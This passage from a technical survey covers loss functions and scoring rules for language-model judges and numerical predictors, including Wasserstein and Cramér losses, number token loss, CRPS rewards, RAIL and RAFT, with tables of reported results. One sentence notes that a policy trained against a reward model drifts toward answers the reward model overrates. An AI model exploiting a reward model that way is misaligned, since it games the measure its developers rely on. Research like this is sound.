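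Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, among losses that raise the gaps between cumulative distributions to a power $p$, only $p = 2$ gives the right gradient on average. The gradient of a squared gap is proportional to the gap, so the gradients from single votes average to the gradient from the full distribution. With $p = 1$, the gradient depends only on the sign of the gap, so averaging it over single votes works like a majority vote at each cut-off.

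For the main test of ordered prediction, the network took 90 features of a song as input and assigned a probability to each year from 1922 to 2011. It had one hidden layer of 100 units and made 40 passes through the training data. The Cramér version had the lowest root mean squared error on the test songs, at 8.89 years, which was comparable to the error of a network that earlier researchers had trained directly on squared error. It also had the lowest Wasserstein loss. The KL version had a slightly better log loss than the Cramér version. The Wasserstein version learned slowly and did significantly worse.

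The network trained on the Wasserstein loss did worse than the Cramér network even when measured by the Wasserstein loss. False certainty can't explain this, because the Wasserstein loss rewards certainty on the median. The problem was probably optimisation. Under a softmax, the Wasserstein loss gives each logit a gradient proportional to that year's predicted probability, so a network that is nearly certain of a wrong year gets almost no gradient towards the right one. The Cramér distance has the same weakness, but it doesn't drive the network towards certainty. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because its gradient on the correct logit is strongest when that year's probability is near zero.

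The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a model to predict the brightness of pixels in photographs of faces. The Cramér version had lower Wasserstein and Cramér losses than the KL version but a higher log loss, and Wasserstein training failed. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* and some other earlier papers had got good results only after adding a KL term, and Bellemare and colleagues suspected that biased gradients were also the reason for this.

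### Number token loss

Language models normally learn to write numbers with cross-entropy loss, which treats a 3 as no closer to 4 than to 9. In *Regress, Don't Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025) added a second penalty, number token loss, that applies only where the correct token is a number. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes its two variants as the squared error of the expected score and the Wasserstein distance to the correct digit, each averaged over all the number tokens in the text. If the correct digit is 5, the squared-error penalty is 0 for a model that puts half its probability on 4 and half on 6. The Wasserstein penalty for that model is 1, and it reaches 0 only when all the probability is on 5.

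The Wasserstein version therefore looks safer when each question has one right answer, but the order reverses when labels vary. On their software page, AI4SD's *Number Token Loss*, the developers recommend adding 0.3 times the new loss to the cross-entropy. Applied to the 40/60 raters, the sum of cross-entropy and a multiple of the Wasserstein term is lowest at these probabilities:

| Weight on the Wasserstein term | Best probability for a rating of 4 |
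|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 63% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 80% |

Cross-entropy rules out complete certainty, because its penalty becomes infinite if the judge gives a probability of 0 to a rating that some raters choose. It weakens the incentive for false certainty but doesn't remove it, so the judge is still somewhat overconfident at any weight above 0. With the squared version, cross-entropy solves the problem entirely, because the honest report already ties with many others for the lowest squared error, and cross-entropy breaks the tie in its favour whatever the weight.

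Zausinger and colleagues found that a model trained with number token loss could match a regression head, an extra output layer that produces a number directly, and that the loss still helped in models of 3 billion parameters. However, *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) shows that cross-entropy alone is a valid way to train a model to write out numerical predictions, so the distance term is not strictly necessary. With enough data, a model trained with cross-entropy already assigns more probability near the true value than far from it, and a distance term can at most help it reach that point sooner.

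An independent test suggests that much of the benefit of distance penalties comes from making individual predictions less scattered. *HouseholdBench* (2026) measures how well language models predict the finances and economic expectations of US households. It fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, on about 100,000 examples, once with cross-entropy alone and once with number token loss added. It then scored single predictions and combinations of 16 predictions for the same question. Lower scores in the table are better.

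| Measure and model | One prediction: cross-entropy | One prediction: loss added | 16 combined: cross-entropy | 16 combined: loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative absolute error, 4B | 1.164 | 1.117 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| Relative absolute error, 27B | 1.101 | 1.050 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| Error in predicted probabilities, 4B | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Error in predicted probabilities, 27B | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

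The added loss reduced the error of single numerical predictions by 4% to 5%, but it reduced the error of 16 combined predictions by less than 1%. Combining predictions removes scatter, and the models trained without the added loss had more scatter. On the tasks where the model predicts probabilities, about half of the advantage remained after predictions were combined. Fine-tuning with either loss also made the larger model's single numerical predictions worse than before fine-tuning, when its error was 1.007.

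### A successor built on similarity

Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, replaced the fixed price per step with a measure of similarity between digits. Let $r_i$ be the model's probability for digit $i$ minus the target, which is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Their main term, based on a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

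$$\sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}\, r_i r_j, \qquad S_{ij} = e^{-(i-j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The similarity $S_{ij}$ is 1 for identical digits and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. In the main experiments $\sigma$ is 2, so a model that puts all its probability on a digit one step from the truth receives a penalty of 0.24. The penalty is 0.79 for two steps, 1.35 for three and 1.73 for four. It never rises above 2, so misses of six and nine receive nearly the same penalty.

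This formula also gives the Brier score if different digits have no similarity, and the RPS if $S_{ij}$ is minus half the distance between $i$ and $j$. Like these two, the MMD term is quadratic in the model's probabilities, and its average over many votes is lowest when those probabilities match the raters' true shares. It therefore has no false-certainty problem, and adding cross-entropy to it, as Zuo and colleagues do, doesn't change where the average is lowest.

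They also add a smoothness term, which penalises the model when similar digits have very different values of $r_i$. They tested the whole loss against cross-entropy and the Wasserstein version of number token loss, among others. These are the results on short arithmetic problems, with the percentage of exact answers and the mean absolute error:

| Model | Exact: cross-entropy | Exact: number token loss | Exact: smooth MMD | Error: cross-entropy | Error: number token loss | Error: smooth MMD |
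|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.39 | 44.79 | 45.93 | 3.38 | 3.56 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.83 | 52.05 | 53.83 | 2.62 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.94 | 60.02 | 64.06 | 2.07 | 2.36 | 1.88 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.04 | 67.01 | 71.96 | 1.28 | 1.66 | 1.16 |

Smooth MMD gave exactly correct answers most often with all four models. Number token loss, which penalises numerical distance, produced larger numerical errors than plain cross-entropy with every model, and fewer exactly correct answers with SmolLM3 and Llama3. Both have single tokens for numbers up to 999, so one wrong token can be off by hundreds, and the distance term may outweigh the cross-entropy. In the Qwen models each digit is a separate token, and the loss penalises an error of one in the hundreds digit as much as an error of one in the units digit.

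The gains were much larger for reading the time from pictures of clocks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images, read 46.39% of clocks correctly after cross-entropy training, 68.68% with number token loss and 74.30% with smooth MMD. The average error fell from 87 minutes with cross-entropy to 58 with number token loss and 51 with smooth MMD.

Two of Zuo and colleagues' checks suggest that these gains come mainly from something other than distance. In the first, they dropped the smoothness term and shuffled the digits in the similarity table, so that 3 might count as close to 8 and far from 4. If knowledge of distance were the main cause, shuffling should have removed most of the gain.

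| Training | Clocks read correctly | School maths problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.39 | 54.97 |
| MMD term, shuffled digits | 67.98 | 56.17 |
| MMD term, true distances | 68.61 | 57.16 |

On clocks, the version with shuffled distances gained 21.6 points, compared with 22.2 for the true distances. On GSM8K, it achieved a little over half the gain from the true distances. Zuo and colleagues correctly stress that the true distances did best on all five datasets, but most of the improvement on clocks came from adding an extra penalty on number tokens, whether or not the distances were correct.

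The other check used the smoothness term without the MMD term. This version read 75.14% of clocks correctly, slightly more than the full loss and the best result on clocks, even though the smoothness term alone can penalize a near miss more than a far one. If the correct digit is 5 and the model is certain of 6, two very similar digits have opposite values of $r_i$, and the term is about 9.5 before weighting. If the model is certain of 9, the term is about 6.2. In the full loss, the MMD term outweighs this difference, so the far miss gets the larger penalty.

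### Rewarding a set of predictions

The penalties so far are calculated from the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning can instead reward each complete prediction a model writes. The usual reward is minus the squared distance from the target. This corresponds to the last column of the table of raters, so it pushes the model to give the same prediction every time. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, sampled several predictions for each question and used the CRPS to score them as a group.

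Like the RPS, the CRPS is the mean absolute error minus a spread term, which is half the average distance between two predictions. To see why, take any cut-off $t$ on the number line, and let $F$ be the share of predictions at or below it. If the target is above $t$, a random prediction is on the wrong side with probability $F$. Two random predictions are on opposite sides of $t$ with probability $2F(1-F)$. Subtracting half of this from the first probability gives

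$$F - F(1-F) = F^2$$

If the target is at or below $t$, the same steps give $(1-F)^2$. The CRPS adds up exactly these squared gaps. The distance between two numbers is the length of the range of cut-offs that separate them, so adding up over all cut-offs turns the first probability into the mean absolute error and the second into the average distance between predictions.

Park and colleagues reward each prediction by how much it improves the set, which they find by removing that prediction and recalculating. In their example, the target is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8.

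| Predictions kept | Mean absolute error | Spread term | CRPS | Reward for the removed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.89 | |
| 4, 8 (3 removed) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3, 8 (4 removed) | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 3, 4 (8 removed) | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the set, so it makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. With squared-error rewards of −4, −1 and −9 for 3, 4 and 8, it would make 3 and 4 more likely and 8 less likely. The prediction of 8 is the furthest from the target of 5, but it is the only one above it. The mean of all three predictions is 5, and without the 8 it would be 3.5.

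This reward is only approximately honest, because the average spread includes each prediction's distance from itself, which is zero. With $n$ predictions, this makes the spread term too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. For the 40/60 raters, a model rewarded on 12 predictions at a time would do best by giving a rating of 4 a probability of 61%, close to the true 60%. With two predictions, the best probability would be 70%. With one, the spread term is zero, so the reward is the absolute error again.

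Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time or memory use of programs from their code, and the chemical properties of molecules from their written formulas. The model made 12 predictions per question during training. At test time, they averaged 32 predictions. They also tried a version that kept the removal step but replaced the CRPS with a log score.

| Test | Cross-entropy fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Log-score reward | CRPS reward |
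|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (Spearman, higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Memory use (Spearman, higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Solubility (error, lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy (error, lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.368 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity (error, lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 | 0.776 |

The CRPS reward performed best on all five. The log-score reward, which is not designed around distance, was often close behind, and on hydration energy it achieved nearly all of the CRPS reward's improvement over squared error. Scoring the predictions as a set seems to matter at least as much as how the score treats distance.

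The squared-error reward produced false certainty. When the model predicted lipophilicity, the standard deviation of its predictions was 0.056, against 0.219 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.128 with the CRPS reward. Park and colleagues also built intervals that should contain the target 90% of the time. After they applied the same statistical correction to every method, the share of targets inside the intervals differed from 90% by 42 percentage points with the squared-error reward, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 3 with the CRPS reward.

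Running time was an exception. The model trained on the CRPS reward had a worse CRPS than the fine-tuned model, 0.339 against 0.307, because its predictions were too narrow on a few difficult programs. Park and colleagues note that the order reverses if the worst 2% of cases are left out, but those cases should still count because a score of this kind is supposed to penalise confident mistakes.

### Brier against CRPS on ordered bins

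In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the test that most resembles a rating scale. Running a new version of a GPU program to measure its speed takes time, so they asked a language model to predict the speed from the code. The model gives a probability to each of eight ordered bins, from much slower than a reference version to more than four times as fast. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, with three rewards. The first was 1 for choosing the correct bin and 0 otherwise. The second added 1 minus the Brier score, and the third added 1 minus the CRPS. Their CRPS is the RPS divided by seven, and their Brier score is half the usual one, so that both run from 0 to 1.

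They tested the models on 480 programs with three measures. For the first, they ranked the programs by expected speed, took the top 1% to 50%, and compared the fastest program in that group with the fastest of all. The second was calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and how often it chose the correct bin. The third was the distance between the speed-up in the model's most probable bin and the measured one. The untrained model scored 82.88%, 0.441 and 0.643, and training changed these as follows:

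| Reward | Speed recovered (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Forecast error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct bin and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The nominal Brier reward beat the distance-sensitive CRPS reward on ranking and calibration. Khan and colleagues had expected the reverse and concluded that accounting for the order of the bins does not by itself improve ranking. The calibration measure favours the Brier reward because it counts only exact matches. The ranking measure does not favour it in the same way, because it uses the expected speed, which depends on the value of every bin. Forecast error, which measures distance directly, was higher in all three trained models than in the untrained one, but the CRPS reward increased it least.

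The two added rewards differ in strength as well as in how they treat distance, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of distance. Suppose the correct bin is 5 and the model divides its probability between 5 and 6. The CRPS used here is then exactly one seventh of the Brier score used here, whatever the division. Moving from certainty on 6 to an even split raises the Brier reward by 0.75 but the CRPS reward by only 0.11, while the reward for the correct bin can still add a full point. The CRPS term may therefore have been too weak to matter for near misses, which is consistent with the CRPS row being close to the row with no added term. A fair test would use a larger weight for the CRPS term, and might well give a different result.

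The gap on ranking is also small relative to the noise. The Brier and CRPS models differ by 3.1 points, while the untrained model's score had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across three repeats. The repeats sampled new predictions from each trained model without retraining it.

Yan and Guo (2026) describe *Chinese Decision*, a family of models that choose among listed options. Its composite reward subtracts the ranked probability score (RPS) on ordinal questions, but they did not measure what the reward contributed.

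### From numbers to ratings

The argument about the 40/60 raters applies unchanged to judges, and it matters more for them than for most of the tasks above. An arithmetic problem has one answer, so a model should learn to be certain, and the bias of the absolute error does no harm. But raters often disagree about how to rate the same answer, and a dataset may hold only one of their votes. A developer who trains a judge on single votes with an absolute-error term should expect it to be overconfident, even with cross-entropy added. The RPS avoids this, as does combining cross-entropy with the squared error of the expected score. Squared error alone can still produce a useful judge if the developer needs only its mean rating.

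On *HouseholdBench*, distance-sensitive training helped single predictions more than combined ones. It may likewise improve a judge's expected score less than it improves a single sampled rating, because the expected score already combines all the ratings in the judge's distribution. Developers with access to the judge's logits can also calculate the RPS exactly, which avoids the sampling that Park and colleagues needed and the bias from a small number of predictions.

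Some of the difficulties of predicting numbers disappear on a 1 to 5 scale. Each rating is usually one token, so there are no hundreds and units digits to confuse, and no error can exceed four points. On a 1 to 100 scale, a rating can span several tokens and errors can be much larger.

The size of these gains is a poor guide to how much an AI judge would improve. Years and minutes are evenly spaced, but ratings may not be. The song network also had 90 categories, some probably with few examples, so it had much to gain from learning that neighbouring years are alike. A judge with five ratings and thousands of votes for each may learn that neighbouring ratings are alike from cross-entropy alone.

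These experiments also scored every prediction against a recorded fact or a survey answer. A reward model must stay accurate while a policy is trained against it, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Lower numerical error and better-calibrated distributions don't show how accurate a model would remain during that training, and none of these researchers trained a policy against their predictors.

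## Choosing one score from a judge's distribution

Most people who use a judge want one score per answer, to pick the best of several answers or to compare two models. Reducing a distribution to one score implies a penalty, even if nobody chose one. Suppose the judge's distribution correctly describes how people would rate an answer, and let $Y$ be a rating drawn from it. The best score $v$ is the one with the lowest average penalty over $Y$.

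- Under exact match, $v$ is wrong with probability $1 - p_v$, so the best score is the most likely rating, or mode.
- Under absolute error, raising the score from $k$ to $k+1$ adds one step of error for every rating at or below $k$ and removes one for every rating above it. The average change is $F_k - (1 - F_k) = 2F_k - 1$. Raising the score therefore helps until $F_k$ reaches one half, which happens at the median.
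- Under squared error, the average penalty is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y] - v)^2$. Only the second term depends on $v$, and it is zero at the mean, which is the expected score.

Reporting the median doesn't cause the false certainty that training on expected absolute error does, because the judge's distribution stays intact.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts the star rating that goes with a short keyboard review. The model assigns a probability of .30 to 1 star, .30 to 3 stars and .40 to 5 stars. The table shows the average penalties for each way of choosing a score, including drawing one at random, as a judge does when it samples its rating.

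| Score | Exact-match error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (5) | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Median (3) | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Mean (3.2) | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.76 |
| Random draw | 0.66 | 1.80 | 5.52 |

The random draw has exactly twice the squared error of the mean, and this is true of any distribution.

### Regression-aware inference

Language models usually generate text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, or by sampling. Greedy decoding suits exact-match scoring. Lukasik and colleagues proposed regression-aware inference (RAIL), which reports the mode, median or mean depending on the metric. Translation researchers call the general idea minimum Bayes risk decoding. They have to search through candidate sentences for the best one, but for ratings a simple formula gives the answer.

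RAIL treats the model's distribution as if it were the true one. Lukasik and colleagues justify this by pointing out that models are trained to predict text with cross-entropy loss, which is strictly proper. Since real models only approximate the true distribution, they also tried sharpening the model's distribution. For their main results, they raised every probability to the fourth power and rescaled. For the keyboard review, this moves the mean from 3.2 to 3.8 and the median from 3 to 5, bringing both closer to the mode.

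RAIL was tested with three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model on 1,500 examples from each of two tasks. In the first, the model rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and RAIL reported the mean of 16 samples. In the second, the model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and RAIL reported the median.

| Task and model size | Greedy | RAIL, unsharpened | RAIL, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
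| Similarity (root mean squared error), smallest | 1.078 | 1.007 | 1.028 |
| Similarity, middle | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| Similarity, largest | 0.628 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| Stars (mean absolute error), smallest | 0.495 | 0.493 | 0.474 |
| Stars, middle | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.285 |
| Stars, largest | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.291 |

The benefit of averaging seems to depend on how spread out the distribution is, and larger models often have narrower distributions. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as models grow. It did for star ratings, where the largest model put nearly all its probability on one rating for most answers. But on sentence similarity, where even the largest model's distribution stayed spread out, the unsharpened mean reduced the error by 6% to 8% at every size.

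The mean is also the best score for ranking answers if the penalty for putting two in the wrong order is the difference between their labels. RAIL doesn't need access to probabilities, because it can average sampled scores instead. On sentence similarity, averaging as few as two samples did slightly better than greedy decoding, and using more than eight added little.

### Mean against mode in four judges

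Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean and the mode using GPT-4o and three small open-weight judges. Each test item had a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. There were 2,985 such items from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters agreed unanimously. The judge earned one point for preferring the better answer and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format, dataset and reasoning. These are the RewardBench results when the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 9:

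| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Ties explain most of the mean's advantage over the mode. Without reasoning, Llama's modes tied on 35% of the items, and on those items the mean was higher for the better answer 69% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties with the mean should add 0.35 × (69 − 50), or about 6.7 percentage points. The actual difference was 7.1. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 points, compared with an actual difference of 4.0. When the modes did not tie, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate.

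A finer scale did not reduce ties between modes. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often than on the coarser scale (20% against 17%), while rounded means tied on only 3% of items. Judges strongly favour round numbers. With reasoning, GPT-4o gave an average multiple of 5 a probability of .036 on MT-Bench but gave each of its neighbours only .002. Fine scales also cause problems with commercial models that reveal only 20 token probabilities. On the 99-point scale without reasoning, those 20 held only about 90% of GPT-4o's probability. There may be no best scale for all purposes, since Liu and colleagues found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range varied with the judge and the dataset.

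Ties are even worse when the judge only writes yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model's reasoning is correct, therefore leaves written verdicts out of its main comparisons and uses the probability of "yes" instead.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried cautious scores. One was the 1st percentile of the distribution, which is the best score if overrating an answer is penalized 99 times as heavily as underrating it. It usually did better than the median. Another was the mean minus a measure of downside risk, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

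### Reasoning narrows the distribution

Asking for an explanation before the rating made the distributions much narrower. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings averaged about 0.8 points on the 1 to 9 scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. With less spread, the mean carries less information beyond the most likely rating. Removing the reasoning improved the mean's performance by 6.5 points on average across the four judges, but the mode's by only 1.4.

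This case against reasoning has limits. Small judges relied heavily on reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers directly, without scoring them. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi also used only one reasoning prompt per format and one line of reasoning per answer. Dadkhahi and colleagues' work on reasoning judges suggests that averaging over several lines of reasoning could recover some of the lost spread, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

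### Does the distribution match people's ratings?

A judge's mean can be useful even if its distribution is very different from the distribution of human ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the Wasserstein distance between the judge's distribution and the human one, and compared it with the distance when all the judge's probability was placed on its mode or its mean.

HelpSteer2 contains several human ratings of each answer, from 0 to 4, for five qualities. Each judge's full distribution was closer to the human ratings than its mode or mean, for all five qualities and both judges tested. For helpfulness, GPT-4o's distribution was 0.75 points from the human ratings on average, compared with 0.87 for its mode and 0.88 for its mean. The mode and mean are easy to beat in this comparison, because a single score can't match every human rating when raters disagree.

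MT-Bench records which of two answers people preferred, and using the judge's distribution helped little there. It slightly reduced the Wasserstein distance to people's votes when GPT-4o scored the answers, but increased it when Llama ranked them directly. The measure may partly explain this, because MT-Bench has fewer than two votes per pair on average, and the Wasserstein distance to a few votes favours false certainty (see the previous section). HelpSteer2 also has a limited number of ratings per answer, so the distribution's success there is more convincing because it came despite this bias.

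The spread of a judge's distribution correlates only weakly with human disagreement. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's standard deviation correlated with that of the human raters at 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but at about zero for complexity and verbosity.

### Information lost by taking the mode

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two rating distributions can have the same mode but different means. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability .90 and a 5 with probability .10, and gives another answer a 4 with probability .60 and a 5 with probability .40. Both modes are 4, but the means are 4.1 and 4.4.

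However, the proof only shows that such pairs exist, and distributions with different modes can also have the same mean. Any single number loses information, so the case for the mean has to rest on experiments.

*TrustJudge* tests how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its direct comparison of them. A tie in one but not the other counts as a conflict. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, written ratings from 1 to 5 conflicted with the comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. Taking the expected score on the same scale reduced this to 17.1%, and the full method, which also uses a 100-point scale, reduced it to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the full method reduced conflicts from 28.0% to 22.6%.

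Greater consistency did not bring much greater accuracy. When *TrustJudge* tested which score was closer to a human-verified reference on the five-point scale, its method won against the written rating 45% to 57% of the time, depending on the judge. This test favors the mode, because a mean that is slightly off can't beat a written rating that exactly matches the reference.

### Unstable and crowded ratings

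Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how much is lost when judges write a rating. They had 12 judges rate the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings for each answer. For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the most common rating for that answer. For the least consistent, 40% to 50% did. Sampling from a spread-out distribution should produce this variation, but it makes any single rating a poor summary of the distribution.

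The ratings were also crowded near the top. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8, and two of the stronger judges gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Llama 70B's main weakness was giving both answers the same score. On the five-point scale, it tied 42.5% of pairs, scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% and got the order wrong in only 7.4%.

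Girrbach and colleagues then compared written ratings from 1 to 10 with expected scores. The first pair of columns gives average accuracy at choosing the better of two answers, with ties broken at random. The second pair gives the average correlation with reference ratings, and the third gives the rank correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ordering of 22 answers per prompt.

| Judge | Accuracy: written | Accuracy: expected | Ratings: written | Ratings: expected | Ranking: written | Ranking: expected |
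|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

For the first three judges, the expected score helped separate answers but barely changed the correlation with reference ratings. This fits the evidence that it helps mainly by breaking ties.

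Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure to poorly calibrated logits, but the scale may also be responsible. Qwen models write each digit as a separate token, so a rating of 10 starts with the token "1". A method that reads only the first token could count a 10 as a 1, which would lower the scores of the best answers most and could explain the negative correlation. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this problem.

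### What a mean hides

An expected score depends on the numbers attached to the ratings. An answer certain to get a 4 has the same mean as one with an even chance of a 3 or a 5. If people see the step from 4 to 5 as larger than the step from 3 to 4, the second answer should score higher. The mode and median don't depend on the spacing between ratings, and Wang, Zhang and Choi note that, of their methods, only those based on expectations assume a spacing.

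They also tested a way to compare two answers using only the order of the ratings. It draws one rating at random from each answer's distribution and picks the answer whose rating is more likely to be higher. On RewardBench, this was almost as accurate as the mean, at 87.8% against 88.0% for GPT-4o and 78.9% against 79.3% for Llama. Assuming equal steps between ratings therefore didn't visibly reduce accuracy in these comparisons, and a developer who distrusts the assumption can avoid it with little loss. The method can in principle rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, but with these judges it did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

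As with human ratings, the mean also hides disagreement, since an even split between 1 and 5 has the same mean as a unanimous 3. The median doesn't help, because with an even split every score from 1 to 5 has the same expected absolute error. The mode is tied between 1 and 5, so choosing either is arbitrary. If the difference between a divisive answer and a mediocre one matters, the judge has to report a second number, such as the standard deviation or the share of ratings at each end.

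Judges may rarely show such splits in practice. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how far judges' distributions were from having a single peak. A distribution with one peak scores 0 on their measure, and an even split between 1 and 9 scores 0.78. On the 1 to 9 scale, GPT-4o averaged at most 0.012 and Llama at most 0.040. If people are divided into camps, the judge's distribution may therefore not show the division, whichever score the developer takes from it.

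The same choice arises when several judges vote. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't change the result. If two judges find that a requirement is met and one does not, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. But for a yes-or-no question the mean is more informative, because 0.67 shows that the judges split two to one, while a median of 1 could also come from a unanimous vote.

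### What can be gained without retraining

A developer who can read a judge's probabilities can switch from the mode to the mean with almost no extra work. The switch should help most when choosing between similar answers, and least when the judge is nearly certain or the goal is to match people's exact ratings. If only the written ratings are available, averaging several samples is a reasonable substitute.

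The switch needs checking on some labelled answers first. Prometheus scored zero on Girrbach and colleagues' comparisons when they used its expected score, because it did not follow the instruction to write only a rating. Checking that the rating tokens hold most of the probability would catch this failure, but might not catch the one with Qwen. Girrbach and colleagues also trained a small classifier on each judge's internal activations, without changing the judge. This raised accuracy at choosing the better answer to 0.78 for Qwen and to 0.73 for Prometheus, whose written ratings had reached 0.66.

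No choice of score can add information that the distribution lacks. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) computed expected scores from a Mistral-7B model that had not been trained as a judge. Those scores had an average correlation of only 0.247 with the reference scores across four datasets. Improving a judge like that requires changing its distribution, for example by training it with a loss on its expected score.

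## Judges trained with squared error: RAFT, TRACT and REAL

The best-known open judges learned to rate with cross-entropy. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) set out to build an open substitute for GPT-4 as a judge, using training data generated by GPT-4, which they called the Feedback Collection. They wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, GPT-4 also wrote five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining each score. This produced 100,000 rated answers, 20,000 at each score. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write the feedback first and the score last.

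Because cross-entropy ignores the order of the ratings, researchers have also trained judges on the squared error of the expected score. RAFT first used this error as a fine-tuning loss, TRACT then combined it with written reasoning, and REAL later turned it into a reward for reinforcement learning.

### The RAFT loss

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, proposed training a model directly on the number that an evaluator will later read from it. With $\hat{y}$ for the expected score, their regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) loss is

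$$\left(\hat{y} - y\right)^2, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

RAIL, from the previous section, computes the same $\hat{y}$ but leaves the model unchanged.

RAFT pushes the ratings' logits in different directions than cross-entropy does. Its push on the logit of rating $k$ is $2(y - \hat{y})\,p_k\,(k - \hat{y})$. For example, when the label $y$ was 4, judge B from the first section gave the five ratings probabilities of (.40, .05, .10, .40, .05), so its expected score $\hat{y}$ was 2.65.

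| Rating | Push under cross-entropy | Push under RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| 4 | +0.60 | +1.46 |
| 5 | −0.05 | +0.32 |

RAFT pushes up the ratings of 3 and 5 as well as the correct 4, because pushing up any rating above the current expected score of 2.65 raises that score. It stops pushing once the expected score is correct, so Judge A, at 4.05, gets almost no push even though it gave the correct rating a probability of only .40.

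RAFT's gradient also vanishes when the judge puts all its probability on one rating, even a wrong one. If that rating is 1 and the label is 5, the penalty is 16 but the gradient is zero. The Wasserstein loss had the same weakness in the song experiment. Cross-entropy doesn't have this weakness, which is one reason to keep some of it in the loss.

The original implementation of RAFT doesn't rescale the probabilities of the ratings to add up to 1, and neither does *RELISH* (2026), which tests RAFT against other ways of predicting numbers from text. A judge that puts .90 on 5 and the rest on tokens that aren't ratings therefore has an expected score of 4.5, so the loss also penalises putting probability on tokens outside the scale.

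### TRACT's two stages

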